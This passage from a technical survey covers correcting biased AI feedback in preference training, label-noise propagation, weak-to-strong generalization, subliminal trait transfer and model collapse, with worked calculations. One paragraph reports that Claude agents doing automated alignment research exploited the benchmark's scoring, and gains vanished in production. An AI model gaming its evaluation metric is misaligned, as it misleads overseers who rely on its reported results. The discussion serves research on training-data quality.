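Statistical correction doesn't try to find the wrong labels. It estimates their combined effect on training and subtracts it. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which corrected the share of critical newspaper articles in an earlier example, but here the quantity to correct is the loss that training minimises. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to DPO with the formula

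corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labelled pairs – average of w × (loss with the AI's label – loss with the human label).

The second average covers a smaller set of pairs that have both kinds of label. Where the two labels agree, the losses cancel, so only disagreements affect the correction. The weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets of responses and is 1 if the same model wrote both.

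For example, suppose the AI judge favours long answers, and training must select either a wordy or a concise version of a model. On the AI-labelled pairs, the wordy version has an average loss of 0.50 and the concise version has 0.56, so ordinary training would select the wordy one. On the pairs that people also labelled, the wordy version's loss is 0.50 with the AI's labels but 0.65 with the human labels, so its corrected loss is 0.50 − (0.50 − 0.65) = 0.65. If the concise version's losses on those pairs are 0.56 and 0.58, its corrected loss is 0.56 − (0.56 − 0.58) = 0.58, and training on the corrected loss would select it instead.

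The correction works only if the human labels reflect the preferences the developer wants the model to learn, because the formula counts every disagreement as the AI's error. The AI judge that labels the larger dataset must also label the human sample, and the sample's prompts must be typical of that dataset. A sample made up of suspect pairs, like those in *RLTHF*, would exaggerate the AI's errors unless the developer adjusted for how it chose them.

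The weight w corrects for any difference between the models that wrote the responses in the two sets. It is the product of two ratios, one for each response in a pair. Each ratio is the probability that the model behind the AI-labelled data would write the response, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled data would. If a kind of response is twice as common in the AI-labelled data, pairs containing one such response count double. This works only if the human-labelled data includes every kind of response that matters, since weighting can't make up for a kind that is missing. The probabilities also have to be known or estimated, and errors in them weaken the correction.

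The better the AI judge, the fewer human labels the correction needs. The part of the paper's theoretical error bound that comes from the human sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the AI and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, this part is as small as it would be with an uninformative judge and ten times as many human labels.

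Xia and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They reversed 40% of the preference labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. A model trained on this mixture with ordinary DPO beat the starting model in 83.9% of comparisons. One trained with the corrected version of DPO won 93.3%, close to the 96.1% achieved when all the labels were correct.

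But this experiment reversed labels at random, so it didn't test the method on the biases it is meant to remove, such as a preference for long answers. The "human" labels also came from GPT-4o mini. The comparison left out a model trained only on the one-fifth of pairs with correct labels, so it doesn't show how much the other labels contributed.

### When people are the better raters

Replacing AI labels with human ones helps only if people correct more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce. For any set of items sent to people,

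change in accuracy = share where people are right and the AI is wrong – share where people are wrong and the AI is right.

Both shares refer to the whole dataset. The change is positive only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items they receive, though they can be less accurate overall. DeepMind's raters were much less accurate than the AI on the full set of sentences, but they still improved the result because they received the 280 sentences on which they were more accurate.

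Statistical correction requires more of its human raters because they label a random sample, so they have to be more accurate than the AI on typical items. The same DeepMind raters were not. Even their majority verdict was right on only 80.6% of the sentences, against the AI's 87.7%, so correcting the AI towards their labels would probably have made it worse. The trained fact-checkers who supplied the expert labels would have been a better but more expensive choice.

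Whatever confused the AI about a suspect pair may also confuse people. *RLTHF* couldn't test this because it defined its human labels as correct. People agreed with each other less on the pairs where Jung and colleagues' judges abstained, which suggests that the risk is real.

On matters of taste, one person's rating is so noisy that several people may need to label each item before their combined answer is better than the machine's.

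A developer can check the condition by taking a random sample of the items that go to people, getting expert labels for it, and comparing both the human and machine ratings with those labels. The check needs repeating, since raters improve with practice and developers replace their models, and it will also become harder. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to be more difficult to obtain as AI improves. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which people might still add something, and they rejected tasks most often because the models already did too well.

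## How labelling errors pass into the trained model

Some labels in the finished dataset will be wrong however people and machines divide the work. The harm these errors do in training depends less on how many there are than on which items are mislabelled. A model can learn the right answers despite many scattered errors, yet copy a much smaller number of errors that follow a pattern.

### Scattered errors and patterned errors

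Suppose every message is either a complaint or an enquiry, and chance flips each label to the other category with probability ρ, whatever the message says. Let η be the true share of complaints among messages of some kind. After the flips, the share labelled as complaints is

η(1 – ρ) + (1 – η)ρ = ρ + (1 – 2ρ)η.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

observed share – ½ = (1 – 2ρ)(η – ½).

The best classifier labels a kind of message "complaint" if more than half of such messages are complaints. If the flip rate ρ is below 50%, then 1 – 2ρ is positive, and the observed share of complaints is above one half exactly when the true share is. So the best classifier is the same with or without the flips.

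Finding that classifier takes more data. At ρ = 0.4, the observed share is only a fifth as far from one half as the true share, and detecting a difference a fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many labels. The best classifier also stays the same only if the flips affect both categories equally. If a random 40% of complaints were labelled as enquiries and all enquiries were labelled correctly, a kind of message that is a complaint 70% of the time would be labelled a complaint only 42% of the time, so the best classifier for those labels would call it an enquiry.

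Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and 800 of the messages are sarcastic complaints. If the errors are scattered, about 40 fall on sarcastic complaints. The other 760 are labelled correctly, so the model learns the right answer. If all 500 errors fall on sarcastic complaints, most of that group has the wrong label. A model that can recognise sarcasm, but can't tell the 500 mislabelled complaints from the other 300, will learn to treat sarcastic complaints as enquiries. It will then be wrong on all 800, which is 8% of the messages, even though only 5% of the labels were wrong.

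A model unable to recognise sarcasm couldn't learn this rule, so the damage depends on the student (the model trained on another model's output) as well as the labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that a student that fits a linear model, with error measured in squares, inherits the part of the labeller's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Suppose a labeller's squared error of 5 consists of 4 from one pattern and 1 from another, and that even perfect labels would leave the student with an error of 2. A student that can represent only the smaller pattern ends up with an error of 3, which is better than the labeller's, while one that can represent only the larger pattern ends up with 6. The paper gives an example with these same totals.

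Experiments at OpenAI, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), showed the same contrast between random and systematic errors. The researchers trained simple classifiers, the "students", on a language model's internal representations of science questions. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the students became much more accurate than the labels. The students hardly improved on equally accurate labels from a weaker classifier whose mistakes they could reproduce exactly. When the researchers added random flips to a weak classifier's labels, the students filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as that classifier had been before the flips.

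In a further test on language models, Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed but put all the errors on the longest questions. The students learned this pattern much faster than they learned the errors of an ordinary weak model.

### What gets past a confidence threshold

Sending items to people only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold tends to leave patterned errors in the labels. The machine errors that remain are those the model made with high confidence. Some are random mistakes by an overconfident network, but others occur because the model has learned a wrong rule, which it applies with high confidence to every item that fits.

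For example, a model might learn from a small seed set that messages containing "thank you so much" are enquiries. If 500 sarcastic complaints in a pool of 10,000 contain the phrase, all of them could be labelled as enquiries with scores above the threshold. If the machine labelled the entire pool, these mistakes would add up to an error rate of only 5%, which many buyers would accept.

More human labels may not help, because the threshold loop sends people the items on which the model has low confidence, and its confidence on sarcastic complaints is high. A randomly drawn validation set of 500 items would include about 25 sarcastic complaints with the wrong machine label, but the loop only counts the mistakes. Somebody would have to read them to notice what they have in common.

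A stricter threshold doesn't reliably fix this either. Vishwakarma and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that wrong answers can score as high as right ones.

### Self-training and confirmation bias

Unlike the threshold loop, self-training turns the model's confident answers into its own training data, and the retrained model then labels more items.

FixMatch, a method for images that Google researchers published in 2020, has the model label its own training data at every step. The model first labels a slightly altered copy of a picture, perhaps shifted or mirrored. If its confidence reaches a fixed cut-off, 0.95 in the standard setting, its answer becomes the label for a heavily distorted copy. The model learns from having to reach the same answer with much poorer evidence.

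The loop has no step that corrects a confident mistake, so training can reinforce it, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. Suppose a model labels 500 of the 800 sarcastic complaints as enquiries with confidence above 0.95, and is less sure about the other 300. Training on the 500 makes it more confident that similar messages are enquiries, so more of the 300 pass the cut-off in the next round. The number of wrong labels can grow from 500 to 800 while the average confidence rises, making the model appear to improve.

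A fixed cut-off also fills the early training data with examples from easy categories, because few from the hard ones pass. FlexMatch, a 2021 successor to FixMatch, lowers the cut-off for categories the model has not yet learned well. This adds more examples from those categories, but FlexMatch still relies on the same confidence scores.

Another remedy is to bring in outside evidence about which answers are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a language model's answer is correct from the model's internal activations. The network learns from MMLU questions with known answers, then scores the model's answers to other multiple-choice tests. In some of their experiments, the same model supplied the labels and learned from them, which amounts to one round of self-training. The table shows average accuracy on five tests. The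 three middle rows differ only in which of its own answers the model trained on.

| Training labels | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Its own answers, chosen at random | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| Its own answers, highest confidence | 49.2% | 59.4% |
| Its own answers, highest trust score | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Correct answers | 49.6% | 61.9% |

Choosing training answers by the model's confidence was hardly better than choosing them at random. Choosing them by the trust score worked about as well as training on correct answers, and about 98% of the labels it kept from Qwen3-0.6B were right. Training on randomly chosen answers still raised scores by about six points. Part of that gain probably came from practice at answering in the required format, since these models had no training beyond pretraining.

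The trust score reduces the need for human labels on the new task but still requires labels from a similar task. It became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a different kind of task, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

### Learning from a weaker model

A model can also train on labels from another model, usually a stronger one. Burns and colleagues instead trained a strong model on a weak model's labels, to study what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The weak model took the place of the people.

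They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new items. A larger model, the student, trained on those machine labels, while another copy of it trained on correct labels to show what it could achieve. The result is

share of gap recovered = (student – labeller) / (ceiling – labeller),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the copy trained on correct labels. In one image test, the labeller was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6/18.3 of the gap, or about 42%.

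The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the labeller and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest labellers. Students did worst at predicting human preferences between ChatGPT responses, usually recovering about 10%. Reward models perform this same task, so this result is the most relevant to AI feedback.

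The students did copy errors. They agreed with their labeller more often than the labeller was right, though larger students copied fewer of its mistakes than smaller ones. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that peak required correct labels.

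Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term works only if the student can already judge the answer better than its labeller. It also helped little when copying was very easy. In one test, where the researchers wrote the labeller's answer into each question, it raised the average share recovered from close to zero to about 5%.

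Later theory mostly attributes the gains to some advantage the student has over its labeller. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely the student may fit the labels, and stopping training before the student learns the labeller's errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) show mathematically how a small neural network with plenty of data can correct a simpler model's labels early in training, then get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long, and its bounds imply that the labeller must be accurate and well calibrated. Li and Cai cite the work of Goel and colleagues, discussed earlier, as evidence that students gain more from labellers whose knowledge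 complements their own.

Filtering the labels has since produced much better results. In the *Trust Functions* experiments, OLMo2-1B, which was 43.1% accurate, labelled data for OLMo2-13B. The larger model's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.7% with randomly chosen labels, to 80.9% with the most trusted ones, and to 81.2% with correct answers. Across eight combinations of labeller and student on these tests, training on trusted labels gave results that were statistically indistinguishable from training on correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

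These figures also show a problem with the older measure. The student trained on random labels recovered 83% of the gap under the formula Burns and colleagues used, because it was already far better than its labeller before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the student's own starting point, which gives 12%. A high score on the older measure can therefore mean simply that bad labels did little damage to an able student.

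In 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its models look for better methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days adapting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two Qwen models on a chat dataset. A team of Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. But Anthropic reports that the agents found unexpected ways to exploit the scoring, and warns about methods that fit the metric too closely. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The 97% result therefore applies to one benchmark and doesn't show that the problem is solved.

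### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits as well as its wrong answers. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning; their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In one experiment, they instructed a model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal more often. The effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning, and it could transmit harmful tendencies too.

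van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 filtered sequences for each trait. They compared each student with a control trained on numbers from a model that had no such instruction. The effect appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B, and it was stronger for politicians than for animals. Students trained on numbers from a Qwen model told to favour Trump named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the controls.

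The effect varied considerably. It was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B, almost absent in Ministral 8B from the French company Mistral, and generally weaker when the data consisted of chess moves. Some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. Students can pick up related traits too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students also came to favour colours similar to the one their teacher had been told to prefer, sometimes more than that colour itself.

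Inspecting the data may not reveal the trait. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell numbers generated by a panda-loving model from control numbers, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A more powerful classifier might do better.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes everything it writes, including its numbers. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also changes what it says about cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, the trait almost stopped passing to students.

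A different model represents cats in a different direction, so the traces in the numbers have little effect on it. Blank and colleagues tested this with OLMo and Qwen models that had the same traits. Applying the matching shift to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, although such shifts usually helped a model predict its own numbers.

The effect also may not extend far beyond one method of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. The effect was strongest when this set was of moderate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training.

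The effect also depended on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when its opening instructions were the same as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. It is unknown whether the same limits applied to OpenAI's models, which produced the strongest original results. Those models were trained through a fine-tuning service that did not disclose its method and no longer offers them for the experiment.

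The direct risk for labelling is uncertain because these students learned to reproduce whole sequences, which can carry far more information than a category label or a choice between two responses. But narrow outputs aren't automatically safe. In tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, limiting the numbers to a single digit made the effect stronger. Choosing a labeller from a different model family should remove most of the risk of subliminal transfer, but not ordinary errors, which models from different companies often share.

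### When the test has the same errors

A test can detect inherited errors only if its own labels are free of them. If the same machine labels both the training data and the test data, the test rewards a model for repeating the machine's mistakes:

measured accuracy = true accuracy + share where model and label are wrong in the same way – share where the model is right and the label is wrong.

Suppose a test of 10,000 messages has the errors from the earlier example, with 500 of the 800 sarcastic complaints labelled as enquiries. One model treats every sarcastic complaint as an enquiry and is right about everything else. Its true accuracy is 92%, but it scores 97% because it agrees with the 500 wrong labels. Another model is right about every message but scores 95%, so a developer who trusted the test would choose the worse model.

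Random errors in the test labels would not have this effect. If 5% of the labels were flipped at random, the two models would score about 87.8% and 95%. Both scores would be too low, but the better model would still have the higher one.

Burns and colleagues measured a version of this problem by comparing two ways to choose when to stop training. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched correct labels recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when it best matched the weak model's labels. The researchers couldn't tell from the weak labels when the student had begun to copy the errors in them.

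Collecting more machine-labelled data doesn't show whether a student will be more accurate than its labeller. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical items, machine labels and trained students, where only the unknown right answers differ. The student's squared error is 3 lower than the labeller's in one case and 1 higher in the other. Without expert labels, no procedure can tell the cases apart better than by guessing. Choosing between labellers can still require a manageable number of expert labels, because in their linear setting that number depends on how many labellers there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student.

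## Model collapse under repeated training on generated data

A student model that has learned its labeller's mistakes may produce training data for another model, which does the same for the next. Errors can then build up over generations. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety model collapse.

The best-known results concern models trained on whole stories or pictures that an earlier model generated. Machine labelling, by contrast, usually starts from real items and adds only the labels. If a model labels 10,000 real customer messages, a rare kind of complaint is still among them even when its label is wrong, and somebody can correct the label later. The rare complaint may be missing altogether if the model writes the 10,000 messages itself.

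### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one message in 1,000 is about a safety recall. The probability that a random sample of 1,000 messages contains none is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in a sample with no recall messages will never write one, and neither will any later model trained purely on its output. Another sample might contain three, but the number can still fall to zero in a later generation, and then it can't recover. Neural networks give some probability to things they haven't seen, so in practice the loss is less absolute.

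The data also becomes less varied. Suppose each generation fits a normal distribution to 100 samples from the previous one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the estimate is, on average, only 99/100 of the true variance. After 100 generations, the average variance is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%.

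Most runs keep less variance than this average, because a few high-variance runs pull it up. A typical run keeps only about 13% of the original variance. The centre also drifts by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias in each variance estimate, but a typical run still keeps only about 36%. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that repeated refitting of this kind ends in collapse unless sample sizes grow fast enough or earlier data stays in use.

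Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 samples, the average loss is only 0.01% per generation. But many generators also favour their more likely outputs, often through a setting called temperature. Sampling a normal distribution at temperature 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.9 whatever the sample size, so after ten generations only 35% of the original variance remains.

### The first experiments

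*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, made the problem famous. An earlier version appeared in 2023. The researchers tested simple statistical models, image generators and OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. In the basic design, each new model trained on a fixed-size dataset generated by the previous one.

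Shumailov and colleagues attributed model collapse to three sources of error. A finite sample misses some cases, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. They also distinguished two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, it confuses different kinds of data, and its output looks little like the original data.

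The paper calls the defects irreversible. That is true in a closed loop, where nothing restores the lost information, but a developer who kept the original data can train a new model on it. The paper's language model experiments used OPT-125m, which was tiny even by the standards of 2024.

Collapse in image generators can also take the form of copying training images. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 32,768 real photographs from CIFAR-10 and trained each new model only on the previous one's pictures. The early models produced new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy images from their training data. With 1,024 photographs, the first model was already copying. Each round used the same number of training images, but these increasingly formed tight clusters of near-duplicates, which are easier to memorise. The researchers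 consider this copying a more practical concern than shrinking variance, which usually takes far more rounds to become serious.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Most early experiments discarded each generation's data once the next was ready. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new dataset as large as the original. The researchers then trained a new model either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far, including the original stories.

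When newly generated data replaced the old data, the models became steadily worse at predicting unseen stories, and they declined faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0. By the eighth round, one model was producing non-words such as "lovedk". When the new data was added to the old data instead, the models stayed as good as the first one or improved. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps, but it doesn't show that the data must be written by people.

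Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

The researchers explain the difference with a linear model that predicts a number from d features. Each generation fits a rule to the labels, then relabels the same inputs with the rule's predictions plus fresh random noise. If E is the error of the first model, which trained on real labels, the error after n generations is

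replacement: n × E

accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. The labels added in generation i make up only 1/i of the data at that point, so their noise moves the fitted rule only 1/i as far as it would if each generation's data replaced the previous data. Because the error is squared, that noise contributes only 1/i² as much to it.

The table shows the error as a multiple of E. In the third column, every label comes from the previous model, but the dataset grows as fast as it does with accumulation. The last column approximates the error for a dataset that grows at the same rate with real labels only.

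| Generation | Replacement | Replacement, growing dataset | Accumulation | Real labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

More data slows the growth of the error, but the error stays bounded only if the developer keeps the original labels. The last column also shows how much accuracy a developer loses by adding generated labels instead of real ones.

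### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and generated data. They also used a linear model, but gave the generated labels a fixed flaw, because these labels follow a slightly wrong rule. For a large dataset, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, d the number of features, n the total number of examples and p the share that is generated. The average squared difference between the true rule and the wrong one is c². The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't. A model trained on the mixture ends up a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the wrong one, which gives a squared error of p²c².

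Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 features. With only real data, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples cuts the error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. If 1% of the data is generated, the same increase cuts the error about fiftyfold, from 0.0101 to 0.0002. If 10% is generated, it cuts the error only by about half, from 0.02 to 0.0101.

The paper's best-known claim, that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, is about whether improvement eventually stops, not about sudden damage. In this example, 1% does almost no harm at 10,000 examples, and the harm becomes noticeable only as the dataset approaches a million.

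Giving generated data less weight doesn't solve the problem in this setting. As the dataset grows, the best weight for the generated data approaches zero, which amounts to discarding it.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on children's stories and found that moderate amounts of generated text slowed improvement. They expected progress to stop eventually but did not show that it did. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested one round of pretraining at a larger scale. Mixing rephrased text with natural text did not worsen performance at foreseeable scales, and most of the benefits of synthetic data came from such rephrasing. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch often hurt performance, even when most of the mixture was natural text. Rephrasing probably worked better because it keeps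 much of what the original author knew.

A different training schedule may also help. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that training on a mixture of real and generated data leaves a permanent error, as in *Strong Model Collapse*, but that a simple two-stage procedure avoids it. This result, too, is for linear models.

### Why both sides can be right

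Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit over the generations. Dohmatob and colleagues define it as error that more data no longer reduces. In the table, after 100 generations of accumulation, the error is 1.63 times the first model's and will never exceed 1.64, so the model has not collapsed by the first definition. It has collapsed by the second, because its error is higher than the first model's even though the dataset is 100 times larger.

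The two results also assume different kinds of error. In the accumulation result, the generated labels contain fresh random errors that partly cancel as data builds up. In *Strong Model Collapse*, all the generated labels follow the same wrong rule, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Real generated data probably contains both kinds of error.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and shows that a single paper may switch between them. A claim that collapse is inevitable or solved therefore means little without the definition. For example, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained purely on real data, which is compatible with accumulation limiting the model's error.

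*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the positive result for accumulation to a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. Under standard assumptions, these models avoid collapse even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero, provided that each round has enough samples. The paper also constructs artificial cases that break the assumptions, in which collapse can happen arbitrarily fast despite accumulation.

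### What carries over to machine labels

Both linear models describe machine labelling more closely than generated text, because the inputs are real and only the answers come from a model. A consistent labelling mistake causes the kind of permanent error described in *Strong Model Collapse*. If a machine labels a random 70% of a dataset by the same wrong rule, the error can't fall below 0.49c², however large the dataset is. The formula doesn't apply directly to threshold-based labelling, where the machine labels the items it is most confident about instead of a random share.

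The steady growth in error under replacement applies less well to machine labelling, because it comes from the random noise added in each round. Labelling systems usually keep the model's most probable answer and add no noise. In the linear model, refitting a rule to its own exact predictions leaves it unchanged, so repeating the process neither adds nor removes errors. Training methods that favour simpler rules can still make the rule drift. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite 2020 work by Mobahi and colleagues in which such refitting first reduced overfitting and then shrank the predictions to zero.

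Rare answers can disappear from labels faster than rare items disappear from generated data. A labeller that always gives the majority answer removes minority opinions in one round. A category that is never the most probable answer gets no labels. But the items remain, so people can label them again.

AI feedback falls between the two cases. The prompts may come from real users, but a model writes the responses and another model, or the same one, judges them. The responses can become less varied and the judging model can repeat the same mistakes, but relabelling the existing pairs would fix only the judgements.

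### Fresh data and models that learn from each other

In the accumulation experiments, the original data made up a shrinking share of the total. A developer can also add fresh real data in every round. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analysed this for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. If a share α of each round's data is fresh and real, an error made m rounds ago still counts with a weight of about

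(1 – α)^(2m).

Mixing in a fraction α of fresh real data each round multiplies the model's existing deviation from the true data by 1 – α. The error measure squares this deviation, so with 10% real data, an error's contribution falls to 81% of its original size after one round and 12% after ten. With 50% real data, it falls to 25% after one round.

If every round adds an equal new error, the total levels off at 1/(1 – (1 – α)²) times that error, where α is the share of fresh data. The multiple is about 5.3 with 10% fresh data, 1.3 with 50%, and 1.01 with 90%. These multiples are approximate because the theory gives the size of the total only up to constants and assumes the errors in nearly all rounds are small. An experiment on artificial data over 20 generations showed the same pattern. The output gradually dispersed with 10% fresh data, spread moderately with 50%, and stayed stable with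 90%.

In this theory, even a small, fixed share of real data limits the accumulated error, but the limit may be too high for the model to be useful. This helps explain why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes such shares as insufficient while agreeing that enough human data prevents collapse.

Models also learn from each other's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to every model that trains on it. Stable sources are those that don't change, such as a natural data source or a model that is no longer updated. In this paper, a model collapses when its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. This happens if the model learns, directly or through others, from a model that has no path back to a stable source.

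In one example, a model trains only on its own output, and a second model trains on that output and on a stable source. Both collapse. The second does so despite its stable source because the errors it receives from the first keep growing. Giving the first model a stable source as well would prevent both collapses. A developer who keeps plenty of human data can therefore still suffer if a lasting share of the training data comes from another developer's model that trains only on its own output.

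### Countermeasures

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) surveys the proposed remedies. Most involve the data. Developers can keep the original data instead of replacing it, maintain a high enough share of real data, or use watermarks (hidden statistical marks in a model's output) to find and remove generated items. Other remedies change the training method. The review also repeats two claims that come from different settings. The claim that a small share of generated data can cause collapse depends on a persistent error in very large datasets, while the claim that recovery is nearly impossible depends on a training loop that receives no outside data.

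Watermarks help only if the companies that generate text use them, and few do. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead relies on a model's tendency to assign unusually high probabilities to text it generated. Its training method ignores every word or word fragment that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. The researchers tested it over six rounds, each of which rewrote all the earlier data and added some new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. They report that models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. Models trained the ordinary way did not reliably collapse in fewer than six rounds, even though they were small.

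### Filtering with a verifier

A verifier is a person, program or model that accepts some generated items and rejects the rest. Its effect on a dataset follows from

new odds of error = old odds × (share of wrong items accepted / share of right items accepted).

Suppose 20% of the items are wrong, so the odds that an item is wrong are 0.25. A verifier that accepts 90% of the right items and 10% of the wrong ones reduces those odds to 0.028, so 2.7% of the accepted items are wrong.

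Preventing collapse depends on how much more often the verifier accepts right items than wrong ones, so no single accuracy figure is enough to guarantee it. If each round of training and generation doubles the odds of error, the verifier has to accept right items at least twice as often as wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 80% of right items and 40% of wrong ones would just meet this requirement. If 80% of the items are right, a verifier that accepts everything would be correct 80% of the time, but it would be useless because it removes no errors.

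Rejecting more items also shrinks the dataset, which brings back the random errors of small samples. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this trade-off for linear regression with an imperfect verifier. Whether a round of filtering and retraining improves the model depends on the amount of generated data and the verifier's bias and selectivity. Earlier studies usually assumed that the verifier was perfect or that its errors had a very simple structure.

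The calculation above also assumes that the verifier is equally likely to catch every wrong item. A verifier model with systematic errors accepts some kinds of wrong item as readily as right ones, so filtering doesn't reduce the ratio of those wrong items to right ones. Suppose there is one such item for every 20 right ones, and each model reproduces exactly the mix it trained on. After many rounds, the verifier will have removed nearly all the other errors, but the kinds it misses will still make up almost 5% of the data.

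If the verifier accepts wrong items slightly more often than right ones, filtering increases the share of wrong items. With acceptance rates of 95% for wrong items and 90% for right ones, that share grows from just under 5% to about 8% after ten rounds and 43% after fifty. The two acceptance rates stay constant throughout, and the overall acceptance rate even rises slightly.

Repeated filtering can also make correct but unusual items rarer. If the verifier accepts a rare style of writing half as often as a common one, the rare style's frequency relative to the common one falls to about a thousandth of its original value after ten rounds. Filtering can't restore anything the generator has stopped producing.

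Adding a second AI verifier helps only where its mistakes differ from the first one's, and models share many mistakes. A program that runs code or checks a proof is usually better, because its result doesn't depend on another model's judgment. But *K2-Horizon* found that a checking program can contain the same mistake as the reference solution. No such program exists for matters of taste, so only real human choices can correct drift in the verifier's preferences.

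### How close current training comes

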